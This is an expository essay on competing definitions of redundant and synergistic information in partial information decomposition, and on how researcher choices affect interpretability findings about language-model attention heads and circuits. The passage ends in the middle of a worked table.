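# Interpretability findings when the measure is contested: competing definitions of redundant information and how to report results that depend on them

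## Interpretability measures and the choices researchers make

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Even a small language model contains millions of these numbers, all unlabelled, so a finding usually depends on an *interpretability measure* (or metric), a rule that turns observations of a network's insides into a number or a ranking. The researcher uses the measure to reach a *verdict*, a qualitative conclusion such as "this component matters for arithmetic". Some measures have several defensible definitions, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Partial information decomposition (PID) is an extreme case. It splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*,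 Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposals for how to split it, with no consensus on which is best.

### From activations to a verdict

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which modifies them. A layer typically contains several *attention heads*. For each token, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, and the layer adds the result to the token's list. The model's *activations* are the values that all these parts take while it processes a particular text.

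In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) claim that the middle layers of such models are synergistic and the early and late layers are redundant. They found this pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave each model prompts from six kinds of task, ranging from grammar correction to writing a consoling dialogue, and had it produce 100 tokens per prompt. At every token they recorded the size of each head's output (the L2 norm, or the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which reduced each head to 100 numbers per prompt. For each pair of heads, they computed a synergy value, the information that only the two heads together carry from one token to the next, and a redundancy value, the information that each of the two carries separately. They averaged these values over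 all of a head's pairings to give it one score of each kind. They then ranked the heads on both scores, subtracted one rank from the other, and averaged the differences within each layer. Their evidence for the claim is that these averages rise towards the middle layers and then fall again.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made several choices in this chain. None was a blunder, but an equally competent team could have chosen differently each time. They recorded only the size of a head's output and not its direction, a simplification they point out themselves. They treated each generated token as one time step, and noted that the architecture permits other readings. They ranked heads against one another, so a head could come out as one of the most synergistic in a model where every head carries more redundancy than synergy. Finally, the computation for each pair requires choosing one of the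 19 or more definitions of redundancy.

The evidence described so far is observational. To test whether the synergistic heads do anything important, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what changes. When they ablated heads in order from most to least synergistic, the model's next-token probabilities moved further from their original values than when they ablated heads in random order. This is stronger evidence than a plot. However, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation establishes what one chosen intervention does on the prompts tested, without yet establishing that the behaviour resides only in the ablated component.

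Researchers also use such interventions to find *circuits*, subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) describe the usual method in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activity of one connection with its value on an altered prompt, and records how much the output changes. Averaging over many prompts gives each connection an importance score, and a selection rule, such as a cut-off on the scores, then determines which connections belong to the circuit.

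### Researcher degrees of freedom

*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices in collecting, measuring and analysing data that can change a result. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, and the term comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which begins with an example from roughly 30 articles in one journal. Researchers who measured reaction times had discarded responses for being "too slow", but they defined this differently. Some used a cut-off between 1,000 and 5,000 milliseconds, while others discarded the slowest 2.5% or 10%, or used some number of standard deviations from the mean. Each of these cut-offs is justifiable, so a researcher can in good faith settle on the one that gives the hoped-for answer.

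To show how far this can go, they ran an experiment on 20 undergraduates, some of whom listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles and the rest to an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each participant's father, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.040), even though a song cannot change anyone's date of birth.

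Simmons and colleagues then simulated the problem by generating 15,000 samples of pure noise for each situation and counting how often at least one of the permitted analyses came out significant. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If no effect exists, a single test fixed in advance will produce a significant result 5% of the time.

| Freedom the researcher allows himself | False-positive rate |
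|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, tested singly and averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, accept that most researchers don't try several analyses and pick the best result, but argue that a p-value can still mislead when the choice of analysis depends on the data. Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics test when the problems concern health care, and Republicans when they concern the military. The theory could accommodate a pattern found only among men, because perhaps men are more ideological, or only among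 women, because perhaps women are more sensitive to context. The researcher may make only the one comparison that seems sensible after seeing the data, but different data would have led him to a different, equally sensible comparison. A p-value describes how often the whole procedure would produce such a result across all the data that might have turned up, so it has to account for the comparisons he would have made with other data.

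Gelman and Loken admit that it is somewhat paradoxical to fault researchers for analyses they never ran, but answer that anyone who reports a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that did not occur. They say multiplicity does the most damage when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and would do little harm with large real differences and plenty of clean data.

Computational work adds more choices. Researchers who score the sentiment of news articles can pick from 37 word lists, and Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, cite evidence that switching lists can change both the size and the direction of a finding. They recommend multiverse analysis, which means running all the defensible combinations of choices and reporting the whole spread of results. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, describe an exercise in which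 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Automating the analysis does not remove the choices. *ForkSCOPE* also reports a 2026 experiment in which AI analysts worked from one dataset and one hypothesis, and their results varied about as widely as those of human teams.

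### Different estimates and different definitions

More data would help with some of these choices but not others. The Beatles song's apparent effect on age is noise, so with a hundred times as many participants, the age gap would typically shrink to about a tenth of its size, whichever adjustments the researcher favoured.

Suppose two villages have five households each. In the first, four households earn 20,000 a year and one earns 220,000. In the second, all five earn 40,000. A surveyor who visits only two households in each village may get the average incomes badly wrong, and visiting the other three would correct the error. But two surveyors who visit every household and make no mistakes can still disagree about which village's typical household is better off. One uses the mean, which is 60,000 in the first village and 40,000 in the second, and picks the first. The other uses the median,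 which is 20,000 in the first and 40,000 in the second, and picks the second. More data can't resolve this disagreement, because they have computed two different quantities and called both "typical income".

Statisticians call the quantity itself the *estimand* and the procedure for approximating it the *estimator*. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often leave the estimand unstated, with the result that words like "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers. A practical way to sort a disagreement is to imagine unlimited data and exact computation, and ask whether the disagreement would survive. (Some cases resist sorting. Two sentiment word lists might be two noisy readings of one thing or clean readings of two things, and people can reasonably argue about which.)

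Circuit discovery contains disagreements of both kinds. Computing the exact importance of every connection takes two runs of the model per connection per example. This is too much computation for most purposes, so researchers use shortcuts such as edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a connection's activity by the slope of the output at that point, as if the network's response were linear. Méloux and colleagues can treat any difference between the shortcut and the exact score as approximation error, because both are meant to measure the same quantity. Using more examples would not remove the error that comes from assuming linearity, but the exact calculation does, and they ran it for one small model on one task.

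The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's activity. *Zero-ablation* sets the activity to zero, while *mean-ablation* sets it to its average over the task. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both, on units that a second network extracts from a model's activations. If a component outputs 5 on every input, zero-ablation gives the later layers an input they have never received before, and the model's behaviour may well degrade badly. Mean-ablation replaces 5 with 5, so nothing changes. The model depends on the component for a constant, but the component carries no information about the input. Testing more prompts will not settle which of these facts "importance" should refer to.

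Researchers can sometimes choose between measures by considering which one answers the question they set out to study. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines networks that estimate from an ultrasound video how much of its blood the heart pumps out at each beat. Blanking out the heart's ventricle in two annotated frames and blanking it out in the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the ventricle. The paper treats both experiments as sound but holds that they address different questions, only one of which was under study. The data could not settle which experiment to rely on, so the choice rested on an argument about the study's purpose. Nobody has yet produced an argument that the field accepts for choosing among definitions of redundant information.

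### Entropy and mutual information

PID starts from quantities that are not in dispute. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, in bits. For a variable $X$ whose values have probabilities $p(x)$ it is

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is seldom a surprise. Two fair coins tossed separately have four equally likely outcomes and a joint entropy of 2 bits.

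*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

For the two separate coins this comes to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, because seeing one coin doesn't help predict the other. If someone tosses the first coin and lays the second down to match it, only two outcomes are possible, so the joint entropy drops to 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second coin matches the first only three times in four, a person who has seen the first can guess the second correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%, but the joint entropy is 1.81 bits and the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

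Mutual information has one definition, which depends only on the joint probabilities of the variables. It can be hard to estimate from a finite sample of activations, but if two researchers get different values, the difference comes from estimation error.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

For two sources and one target, mutual information measures how much information each source carries about the target and how much both carry together, but not how the sources' contributions relate to each other. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), which introduced PID, distinguished the possible relationships with three small cases. In each case, the target is a single fair bit that the two sources together determine completely.

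| Case | First source alone | Second source alone | Both together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources copy the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The first copies the target, the second never varies | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to the first |
| The target is the exclusive-or of the sources | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. If the bits are set by two separate coin tosses, someone who sees only one coin has an even chance of guessing whether the two match, and someone who sees both knows. Liardi and colleagues give a more everyday example. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it convey the message synergistically, because neither reveals the message alone, whereas two letters with the same plain message convey it redundantly.

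The answers in these cases follow from how the parts must add up. The information a source carries alone is the sum of its redundant and unique parts, and the redundant part, the two unique parts and the synergy add up to the joint information. In the exclusive-or case, each source alone carries no information, so if no part may be negative, the redundant and unique parts are all zero and the whole bit is synergy. The same reasoning works for the other two cases. *Redundancy functions*, the rules that define how much information two sources share, must therefore agree here as long as they keep every part nonnegative. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) gives general upper and lower bounds on redundancy for such decompositions, and the bounds coincide in all three cases.

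If the target is the "and" of the two coins instead of the exclusive-or, so that it is 1 only when both show heads, elimination no longer determines the split. Each source alone carries 0.31 bits and the two together carry 0.81, which gives three known numbers for four unknown parts. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, could at first only bound the synergy between 0.19 and 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a redundancy between zero and 0.31 bits. Every split in that range fits the probabilities exactly, so choosing one requires a definition of redundancy.

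## Competing definitions of redundant information

For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, call the redundancy $R$, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the synergy $S$. The rules for adding up the parts are three equations:

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

There are three equations for four unknowns, so defining any one part determines the other three, and most researchers choose to define $R$. In the AND gate, each source carries 0.311 bits and the two together carry 0.811, so each unique part is $0.311-R$ and the synergy is $0.189+R$. A researcher who chooses a definition that gives a larger $R$ will therefore also find more synergy.

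Williams and Beer set three conditions for any definition of redundancy, and many formulas meet them. Redundancy must not depend on the order of the sources. The redundancy of a single source must equal its mutual information with the target. Adding a source must never increase the redundancy, because whatever three sources share, any two of them share as well.

### Four formulas

Williams and Beer's own definition, $I_{\min}$, starts from single values of the target. Suppose the AND gate outputs 1. Both coins must then show 1, and a person who sees one of them raises the probability of this output from 1/4 to 1/2, a doubling that is worth 1 bit. The *specific information* of a source about a target value $y$ is the average of such gains over the values that the source takes when the target is $y$:

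$$I(X_i;Y=y)=\sum_x p(x\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

At each target value, $I_{\min}$ takes the smaller of the two sources' specific information, and then averages over the target:

$$I_{\min}=\sum_y p(y)\min_i I(X_i;Y=y)$$

The rationale is that both sources provide at least this much information about the target, whatever value it takes. When the AND gate outputs 0, a coin shows 0 two times in three, which makes that output certain, and shows 1 one time in three, which lowers the output's probability from 3/4 to 1/2. Weighted by probability, output 1 contributes 0.25 bits and output 0 contributes 0.061, for a total of 0.311. The two coins have the same specific information at both outputs, so taking the minimum removes nothing, and all the information each coin carries about the output counts as redundant.

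*Minimum mutual information* (MMI), which Barrett proposed, is simpler:

$$I_{\mathrm{MMI}}=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI) defines redundancy as all the information the weaker source carries about the target. Barrett designed it for Gaussian variables and proved that, when the target is a single variable, every nonnegative decomposition that ignores the relation between the sources agrees with MMI in the Gaussian case. If a target correlates at 0.6 with one source and at 0.4 with the other, for example, the weaker source could be a noisy copy of the stronger one, with the two sources correlated at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The weaker source would then add nothing to the stronger one, so it would have no unique information, there would be no synergy, and all 0.126 bits it carries about the target would be redundant. A definition that ignores the relation between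 the sources has to give this same answer whatever that relation is. Outside the Gaussian, single-target setting, MMI is one convention among several.

Bertschinger and colleagues approached the problem through unique information, and Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, sets out their reasoning. Imagine that one person sees only $X_1$ and another sees only $X_2$, and that both have to make decisions whose payoffs depend on $Y$. If the second person can do at least as well as the first in every possible decision problem, it is hard to see what $X_1$ offers that is unique. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives the exact condition for this. It holds if and only if one could imitate $X_1$'s relation to the target by adding noise to $X_2$. The condition involves how each source relates to the target but not how the sources relate to each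 other, so Bertschinger and colleagues required the same of redundancy. Their measure, BROJA (the initials of its five authors), is the smallest redundancy that meets this requirement and keeps every part nonnegative:

$$I_{\mathrm{BROJA}}=I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-\min_Q I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

$Q$ ranges over all joint distributions in which each source keeps its actual relation to the target. The formula follows from the requirement that redundancy, $R$, be the same in all these distributions. The synergy in each is $I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)+R$. For synergy never to be negative, $R$ must be at least $I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)$ for every $Q$, and BROJA is the largest of these lower limits. Kolchinsky reports that Griffith and Koch independently arrived at the same minimum as a measure of the information the sources carry between them, excluding synergy.

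For the AND gate, the two coins always match under the minimising $Q$. Half the time both show 0 and the output is 0. The other half both show 1, and the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who saw only one coin and the output could not tell $Q$ from the real gate. But under $Q$ the second coin adds nothing to the first, so together they carry 0.311 bits about the output, and BROJA is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.311. Critics object to replacing independent coins with matching ones. Liardi and colleagues record the complaint that BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between the sources.

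The measure $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, by James and colleagues, does take the relation between the sources into account. James and colleagues built it by comparing models that keep some of the pairwise relations among the three variables and drop others. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* derives an equivalent formula for two sources:

$$I_{\mathrm{dep}}=\max\{C^{(2)},\;I_{\mathrm{CI}}(X_1;X_2)\}$$

The first term is the *co-information*, $I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, computed for the most random distribution that keeps all three pairwise relations. By the three equations, co-information equals redundancy minus synergy. The second term is the mutual information the sources would have if the target were their only link. $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ therefore counts as redundant at least the overlap that two sources have only because both reflect the same target.

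For the AND gate the first term is −0.189 bits. The second is calculated by drawing the output first and then drawing each coin separately, using that coin's probabilities conditional on the output. Under output 1 both coins show 1, and under output 0 each shows 0 with probability 2/3. Overall the coins match two times in three, which gives a mutual information of 0.082 bits, and this is the redundancy. $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ also differs from the other three measures on Gaussian variables. In the example with correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, if the sources are uncorrelated, it gives 0.043 bits and the others give 0.126.

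### The AND gate and the two-bit copy

In the *two-bit copy*, the sources are two separate coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each source carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 2, so each unique part is $1-R$ and the synergy equals $R$.

| | AND: redundancy | AND: each unique part | AND: synergy | Copy: redundancy | Copy: each unique part | Copy: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
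| $I_{\min}$ | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Griffith and Koch argued in their early preprint that the AND gate has no redundancy. They reasoned that two sources can specify the same thing about a target only if they carry some information about each other, and two independent coin flips carry none. That leaves 0.311 bits unique to each coin flip and 0.189 bits of synergy.

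The argument for counting the full 0.311 bits as redundant is that the two coins have the same relation to the output. Anything a person could achieve by looking at one coin, they could achieve by looking at the other, so neither coin provides unique information. This view implies that sources can share information about a target without having any about each other. Researchers call this *mechanistic redundancy* because it comes from the gate and not from a correlation between the inputs. Much of the disagreement over AND is about whether it should count as redundancy.

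There is also a case for a value between 0 and 0.311 bits. A quarter of the time both coins show 0, and either one alone then settles the output. When only one shows 0, the other leaves the output open. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, propose measuring redundancy as the most information a variable can carry about the target while adding nothing once either source is known. For AND, Kolchinsky found that the best such variable records whether both coins show 0 and carries 0.123 bits, correcting an earlier published value of zero. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* treats both 0 and 0.311 as defensible, because the three mutual informations do not determine whether the 0.311 bits in one coin are the same content as the 0.311 bits in the other.

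The two-bit copy is a more serious problem for the original definition. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, pointed out that $I_{\min}$ gives a full bit of redundancy here, although one source reveals only the first half of the target and the other only the second half. This happens because $I_{\min}$ compares *amounts* of information, and the sources carry the same amount about every target value. Griffith and Ho make the same point with a target about which each source is stipulated to carry one bit of purely unique information. $I_{\min}$ would take the minimum of 1 and 1 and give one bit of redundancy where there is none. MMI has the same fault. Both measures also imply a full bit of synergy in the copy, which seems to me even harder to accept, since each coin's result can be read from one source alone.

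Harder and colleagues proposed a further condition, the *identity property*, to rule this out. It requires that when the target is the pair of sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For two independent coin flips, the redundancy must therefore be zero, and both BROJA and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ satisfy this.

Not everyone accepts that the redundancy is zero. The four possible targets, 00, 01, 10 and 11, could equally be labelled A, B, C and D, which have no first or second half. If both coins show 0, the person who sees the first coin knows the target is A or B, and the person who sees the second knows it is A or C, so both can rule out D. According to Liardi and colleagues, Finn and Lizier hold that sources that exclude the same possibilities share information in that respect, even when the sources are independent.

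### Measures that allow negative parts

Finn and Lizier's argument belongs to a family of measures that work case by case. Mutual information is an average, and in a single case an observation can mislead. The *pointwise* information that an observed value $s$ carries about the actual target value $t$ is

$$i(s;t)=\log_2\frac{p(t\mid s)}{p(t)},$$

which is negative when the observation makes the truth look less likely than it did before. For mutual information the negative cases never outweigh the positive ones. For a redundancy that one defines case by case they can, and advocates of these measures read a negative result as shared *misinformation*.

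Ince built a measure of this kind from the changes in surprise that the sources have in common. An example shows how the *shared exclusions* measure, by Makkeh and colleagues, works. Two people each see one coin, and the target is the exclusive-or. Suppose both coins show 0, so the target is 0. Their shared knowledge is that at least one coin shows 0. This rules out only the case in which both show 1. Three equally likely cases remain, and the target is 0 in one of them. The shared knowledge therefore lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is $\log_2(2/3)$, or −0.585 bits. By symmetry, the other three cases give the same value. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how sources that carry nothing individually can have nonzero redundancy. What each person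 knows beyond the shared part raises the probability back to 1/2, so each source has +0.585 bits of unique information, and by subtraction the synergy is 0.415 bits. Every nonnegative decomposition of this example gives one bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information.

In the two-bit copy, the same reasoning gives a positive redundancy of 0.415 bits, because knowing that at least one coin shows 0 raises the probability of the target 00 from 1/4 to 1/3.

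### Why axioms have not settled the matter

One way to try to settle the dispute is to list the properties redundancy should have and look for a measure that has them all. Besides the identity property, three candidates matter most, and mutual information has all three. *Nonnegativity* means that no part of the decomposition is below zero. The *target chain rule* means that, when the target has two components, the redundancy about the whole equals the redundancy about the first component plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known. *Invariance under re-encoding* means that renaming the values of a variable, one for one, changes nothing.

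Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about twenty such properties and supplied a proof or a counterexample wherever none existed. For the measures in this section they found:

| | $I_{\min}$ | MMI | BROJA | $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative for two sources | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Identity property | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Target chain rule | no | no | no | no | yes |
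| Invariant under re-encoding | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full decomposition for three or more sources | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

For two sources, these properties do not determine a unique measure. BROJA and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ have the same entries in every row, and both meet Williams and Beer's three conditions, yet for the AND gate BROJA gives 0.311 bits and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ gives 0.082. They differ on further properties, such as whether redundancy may depend on how the sources relate to each other. But that is the point in dispute for the AND gate, so adding an axiom to settle it assumes the answer. Kolchinsky derives a unique redundancy measure from five axioms. One of them requires that adding a source leave redundancy unchanged if an existing source could be imitated by adding noise to the new one. A reader who rejects the decision-theoretic view of information will also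 reject this axiom.

Counting properties doesn't help much either. BROJA satisfies the most, with 16, and Ince's measure the fewest, with 5. But BROJA's 16 include the identity property, which its opponents consider a mistake.

With three or more sources, the difficulty is the opposite, because some attractive properties contradict each other. Rauh and colleagues proved this with an example using only two coin tosses. The first two sources are the tosses, the third is their exclusive-or, and the target is the list of all three. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but all three together carry only 2 bits because any two determine the third. Three separate 1-bit contributions would total 3 bits, so if no part is negative, at least one pair of sources must share information.

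The two sources in any pair are independent of each other and together determine the third, so the target is a re-encoding of that pair. By re-encoding invariance, their redundancy about the target equals their redundancy about the pair itself, which is zero by the identity property. This holds for all three pairs, which contradicts the requirement that some pair share information.

Matthias and colleagues tightened this result. Their proof requires the identity property only for independent sources and holds for three or more sources. It also relies on re-encoding invariance, which Rauh and colleagues had used without saying so. With two sources there is no contradiction, because BROJA has all three properties.

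The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues is that no decomposition can be nonnegative, obey the target chain rule and be invariant under re-encoding. This theorem does apply to two sources, and it does not use the identity property. The proof splits the same target in two different orders. The sources are again two separately tossed coins, and the target has two components, the first coin and the exclusive-or of both coins.

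The second source provides no information about the first coin, so the two sources share none about it. Once the first coin is known, the first source provides no further information about the exclusive-or, so the sources share none about that either, and the total is 0 bits.

The second calculation starts with the exclusive-or. Neither source alone provides any information about it, so again they share none. Once the exclusive-or is known, each coin determines the other, so both sources determine the first coin completely and share 1 bit about it. The total is 1 bit. The two calculations differ only in the order of the target's components, and changing that order only re-encodes the target, so the totals ought to be equal.

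This result is damaging because ordinary information has all three properties, and the proof does not need them in full. It requires invariance only under swapping the target's two components. Instead of full nonnegativity, it requires only that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Matthias and colleagues also show that any two of the three properties are compatible. $I_{\min}$ is nonnegative and invariant, and shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule and is invariant. They also construct a measure that is nonnegative and satisfies the chain rule, but its values depend on the order in which the target's components are listed.

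Finn and Lizier had found a similar contradiction earlier and attributed it to the identity property, which they had also assumed. Dropping that assumption would not have helped, because the chain rule and nonnegativity together imply it. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related theorem, that the chain rule contradicts Williams and Beer's three original conditions. They argue that the conflict arises because learning part of a target can change how the sources relate to each other. In their proof, each of two independent coin flips determines the other once their exclusive-or is known.

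So at least one property has to be dropped. Matthias and colleagues would keep re-encoding invariance above the others. A person's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Chicharro, whose work Liardi and colleagues discuss, would give it up, arguing that what the sources share depends on what the target is made of. On that view, it matters that the target of the two-bit copy consists of two separate bits, and calling its values A to D hides this. Giving up the chain rule is less drastic in theory but causes practical problems. Many studies use a target with several components, such as the joint future state of two parts of a system. Liardi and colleagues warn that, without the chain rule, analysing the components one after another gives results that depend on the order and cannot be added up to a result for the whole.

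### Whether there is a right measure to find

Some researchers may reasonably keep looking for a better measure. Liardi and colleagues gave the known theorems to an automatic theorem prover and asked which properties can hold together. For two sources, a measure that keeps Williams and Beer's conditions must give up only the chain rule, and the other 19 of 20 properties remain possible. No existing measure comes close to having all 19. Liardi and colleagues take this as encouragement to develop new measures, but add that the gap may also be a sign of undiscovered contradictions. I doubt that such a measure would end the argument, because it would have the identity property and would not depend on the relation between the sources, and each of these has informed opponents.

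Another approach is to choose a measure for its practical meaning and accept whatever properties come with it. Blackwell's theorem gives BROJA such a meaning, and Matthias and colleagues allow that a compelling practical meaning can outweigh the loss of the chain rule. But there are other practical meanings. Liardi and colleagues report that Ince extended the decision problem behind BROJA to a broader game-theoretic setting and found that redundancy there does depend on how the sources relate to each other. Other researchers interpret the parts through cryptography, by asking how much of a secret key two parties could agree on while communicating in public. Shared exclusions also has a clear meaning, as the information in what several observers know in common. These interpretations lead to different numbers for the same system, so requiring a practical meaning rules out some measures but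 still leaves more than one.

Accepting negative parts avoids the contradiction that Rauh and colleagues found, but one can then no longer treat information as a quantity that divides into portions, or read the parts as amounts that someone could transmit or use. Matthias and colleagues, three of whom developed shared exclusions, say that whoever proposes such a measure must explain what its negative values mean. They also note that allowing negative parts is not enough to keep the chain rule. One must also give up an elementary principle, such as the principle that a source with no information about the target shares none. Shared exclusions violates this principle in the exclusive-or example, where neither source alone has information about the target but their shared information is −0.585 bits.

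Kolchinsky rejects the *inclusion-exclusion principle*, which all the other definitions assume. Under this principle, the size of a union is the sum of the two sizes minus the overlap. The three equations treat information this way, like areas in a Venn diagram, but Kolchinsky argues that the principle need not hold for information. He therefore defines redundancy and *union information* separately. Redundancy is the most information carried by any signal that one could imitate from each source by adding noise. Union information is the least information carried by any signal from which one could imitate every source. Synergy is what the sources carry jointly beyond their union information. For two sources, the union information equals the minimum in the BROJA formula, so his synergy is the same as BROJA's and only the redundancy can differ.

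His main argument comes from the example with three sources. If independent sources share no information about a target made up of them, then inclusion-exclusion puts the union of the three sources at 3 bits, but the target holds only 2. He drops that principle rather than allow a negative part to bring the total down to 2 bits.

Under Kolchinsky's definitions, the parts can add up to more than the whole. Consider two coins that match 80% of the time and a target that consists of both. Each coin carries 1 bit about the pair, and together they carry 1.722 bits. The redundancy is zero, because no fact about the pair can be worked out with certainty both from the first coin alone and from the second alone. The synergy is also zero, which leaves 1 bit unique to each coin, so the parts add up to 2 bits when only 1.722 exist. Matthias and colleagues argue that the names cannot all be right, since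 the information in one source is either also in the other or it isn't, and if the parts do not add up to the whole, at least one of them is misnamed. Kolchinsky concedes that a single nonnegative decomposition may then be impossible, and mentions the suggestion of using two, one for redundancy and one for synergy. His position seems coherent to me, but it replaces the original problem with another one, and a study that reports what fraction of a system's information is redundant still needs parts that add up.

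One can also accept different measures for different purposes. Matthias and colleagues suggest this when they say that the identity property may suit some legitimate conceptions of redundancy but not others. Liardi and colleagues offer similar practical advice. Someone who thinks that independent sources should contribute only unique information can rule out $I_{\min}$ and MMI. Reading the parts as information that a system could transmit requires nonnegativity. Noisy data require a measure that does not jump when the probabilities change slightly. In an example from Griffith and Ho, two sources agree in all but one case in a thousand. Nonnegativity alone fixes their redundancy at 0.99 bits, but a measure that counts only what both sources determine exactly gives zero.

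For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a measure really captures redundancy. Matthias and colleagues cite neural networks whose artificial neurons learn by increasing or decreasing parts of a decomposition, such as redundancy. These networks learn well, and would still do so if the quantity were not really redundancy. A researcher who wants to describe how a system works has no such test. Liardi and colleagues compared the measures by their formal properties and left their performance on real data to future work, so for now the advice on matching measures to purposes rests on argument rather than on evidence of which measures have led researchers to correct conclusions.

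## Separating the claims that depend on the definition from those that do not

A researcher can make some claims about redundancy and synergy without choosing a definition. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo identify these claims for decompositions that satisfy the three equations and have no negative parts. With two sources, all such decompositions of a given distribution lie on a line segment, and three mutual informations are enough to calculate both ends.

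### The segment

Two sources individually carry information $I_1$ and $I_2$ about the target, and together they carry $I_{12}$. These three quantities are undisputed, and they determine the co-information, $C=I_1+I_2-I_{12}$. Because $C$ also equals the redundancy $R$ minus the synergy $S$, a definition that raises the redundancy must raise the synergy by the same amount.

Call the smaller of $R$ and $S$ the *overlap*, $\delta$. If $C$ is positive, redundancy is the larger part, so $S=\delta$ and $R=C+\delta$. If $C$ is negative, $R=\delta$ and $S=-C+\delta$. With $[C]^+$ standing for $C$ when it is positive and for zero otherwise, one set of formulas covers both cases:

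$$R=[C]^++\delta,\qquad S=[-C]^++\delta,\qquad U_i=I_i-[C]^+-\delta.$$

Only $\delta$ is still free. It cannot be negative, because redundancy and synergy cannot be. As it grows, it uses up the unique information, and the weaker source runs out first. The overlap therefore lies between zero and

$$\delta_{\max}=\min(I_1,I_2)-[C]^+.$$

Goodwell and Kumar had already noted the two ends in work on environmental variables. MMI is the end with maximum overlap, and the end with zero overlap is the two-source form of Hi-Fi, a method for measuring how much each input matters to a prediction.

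Suppose two witnesses report the result of a fair coin toss, each is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. Each report carries 0.531 bits about the toss and the two together carry 0.742, so the co-information is 0.320 bits. If no term in the decomposition can be negative, the overlap can be anything from 0.320 to 0.531 bits.

| | Zero overlap | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|
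| Redundancy | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Unique to each witness | 0.211 | 0 |
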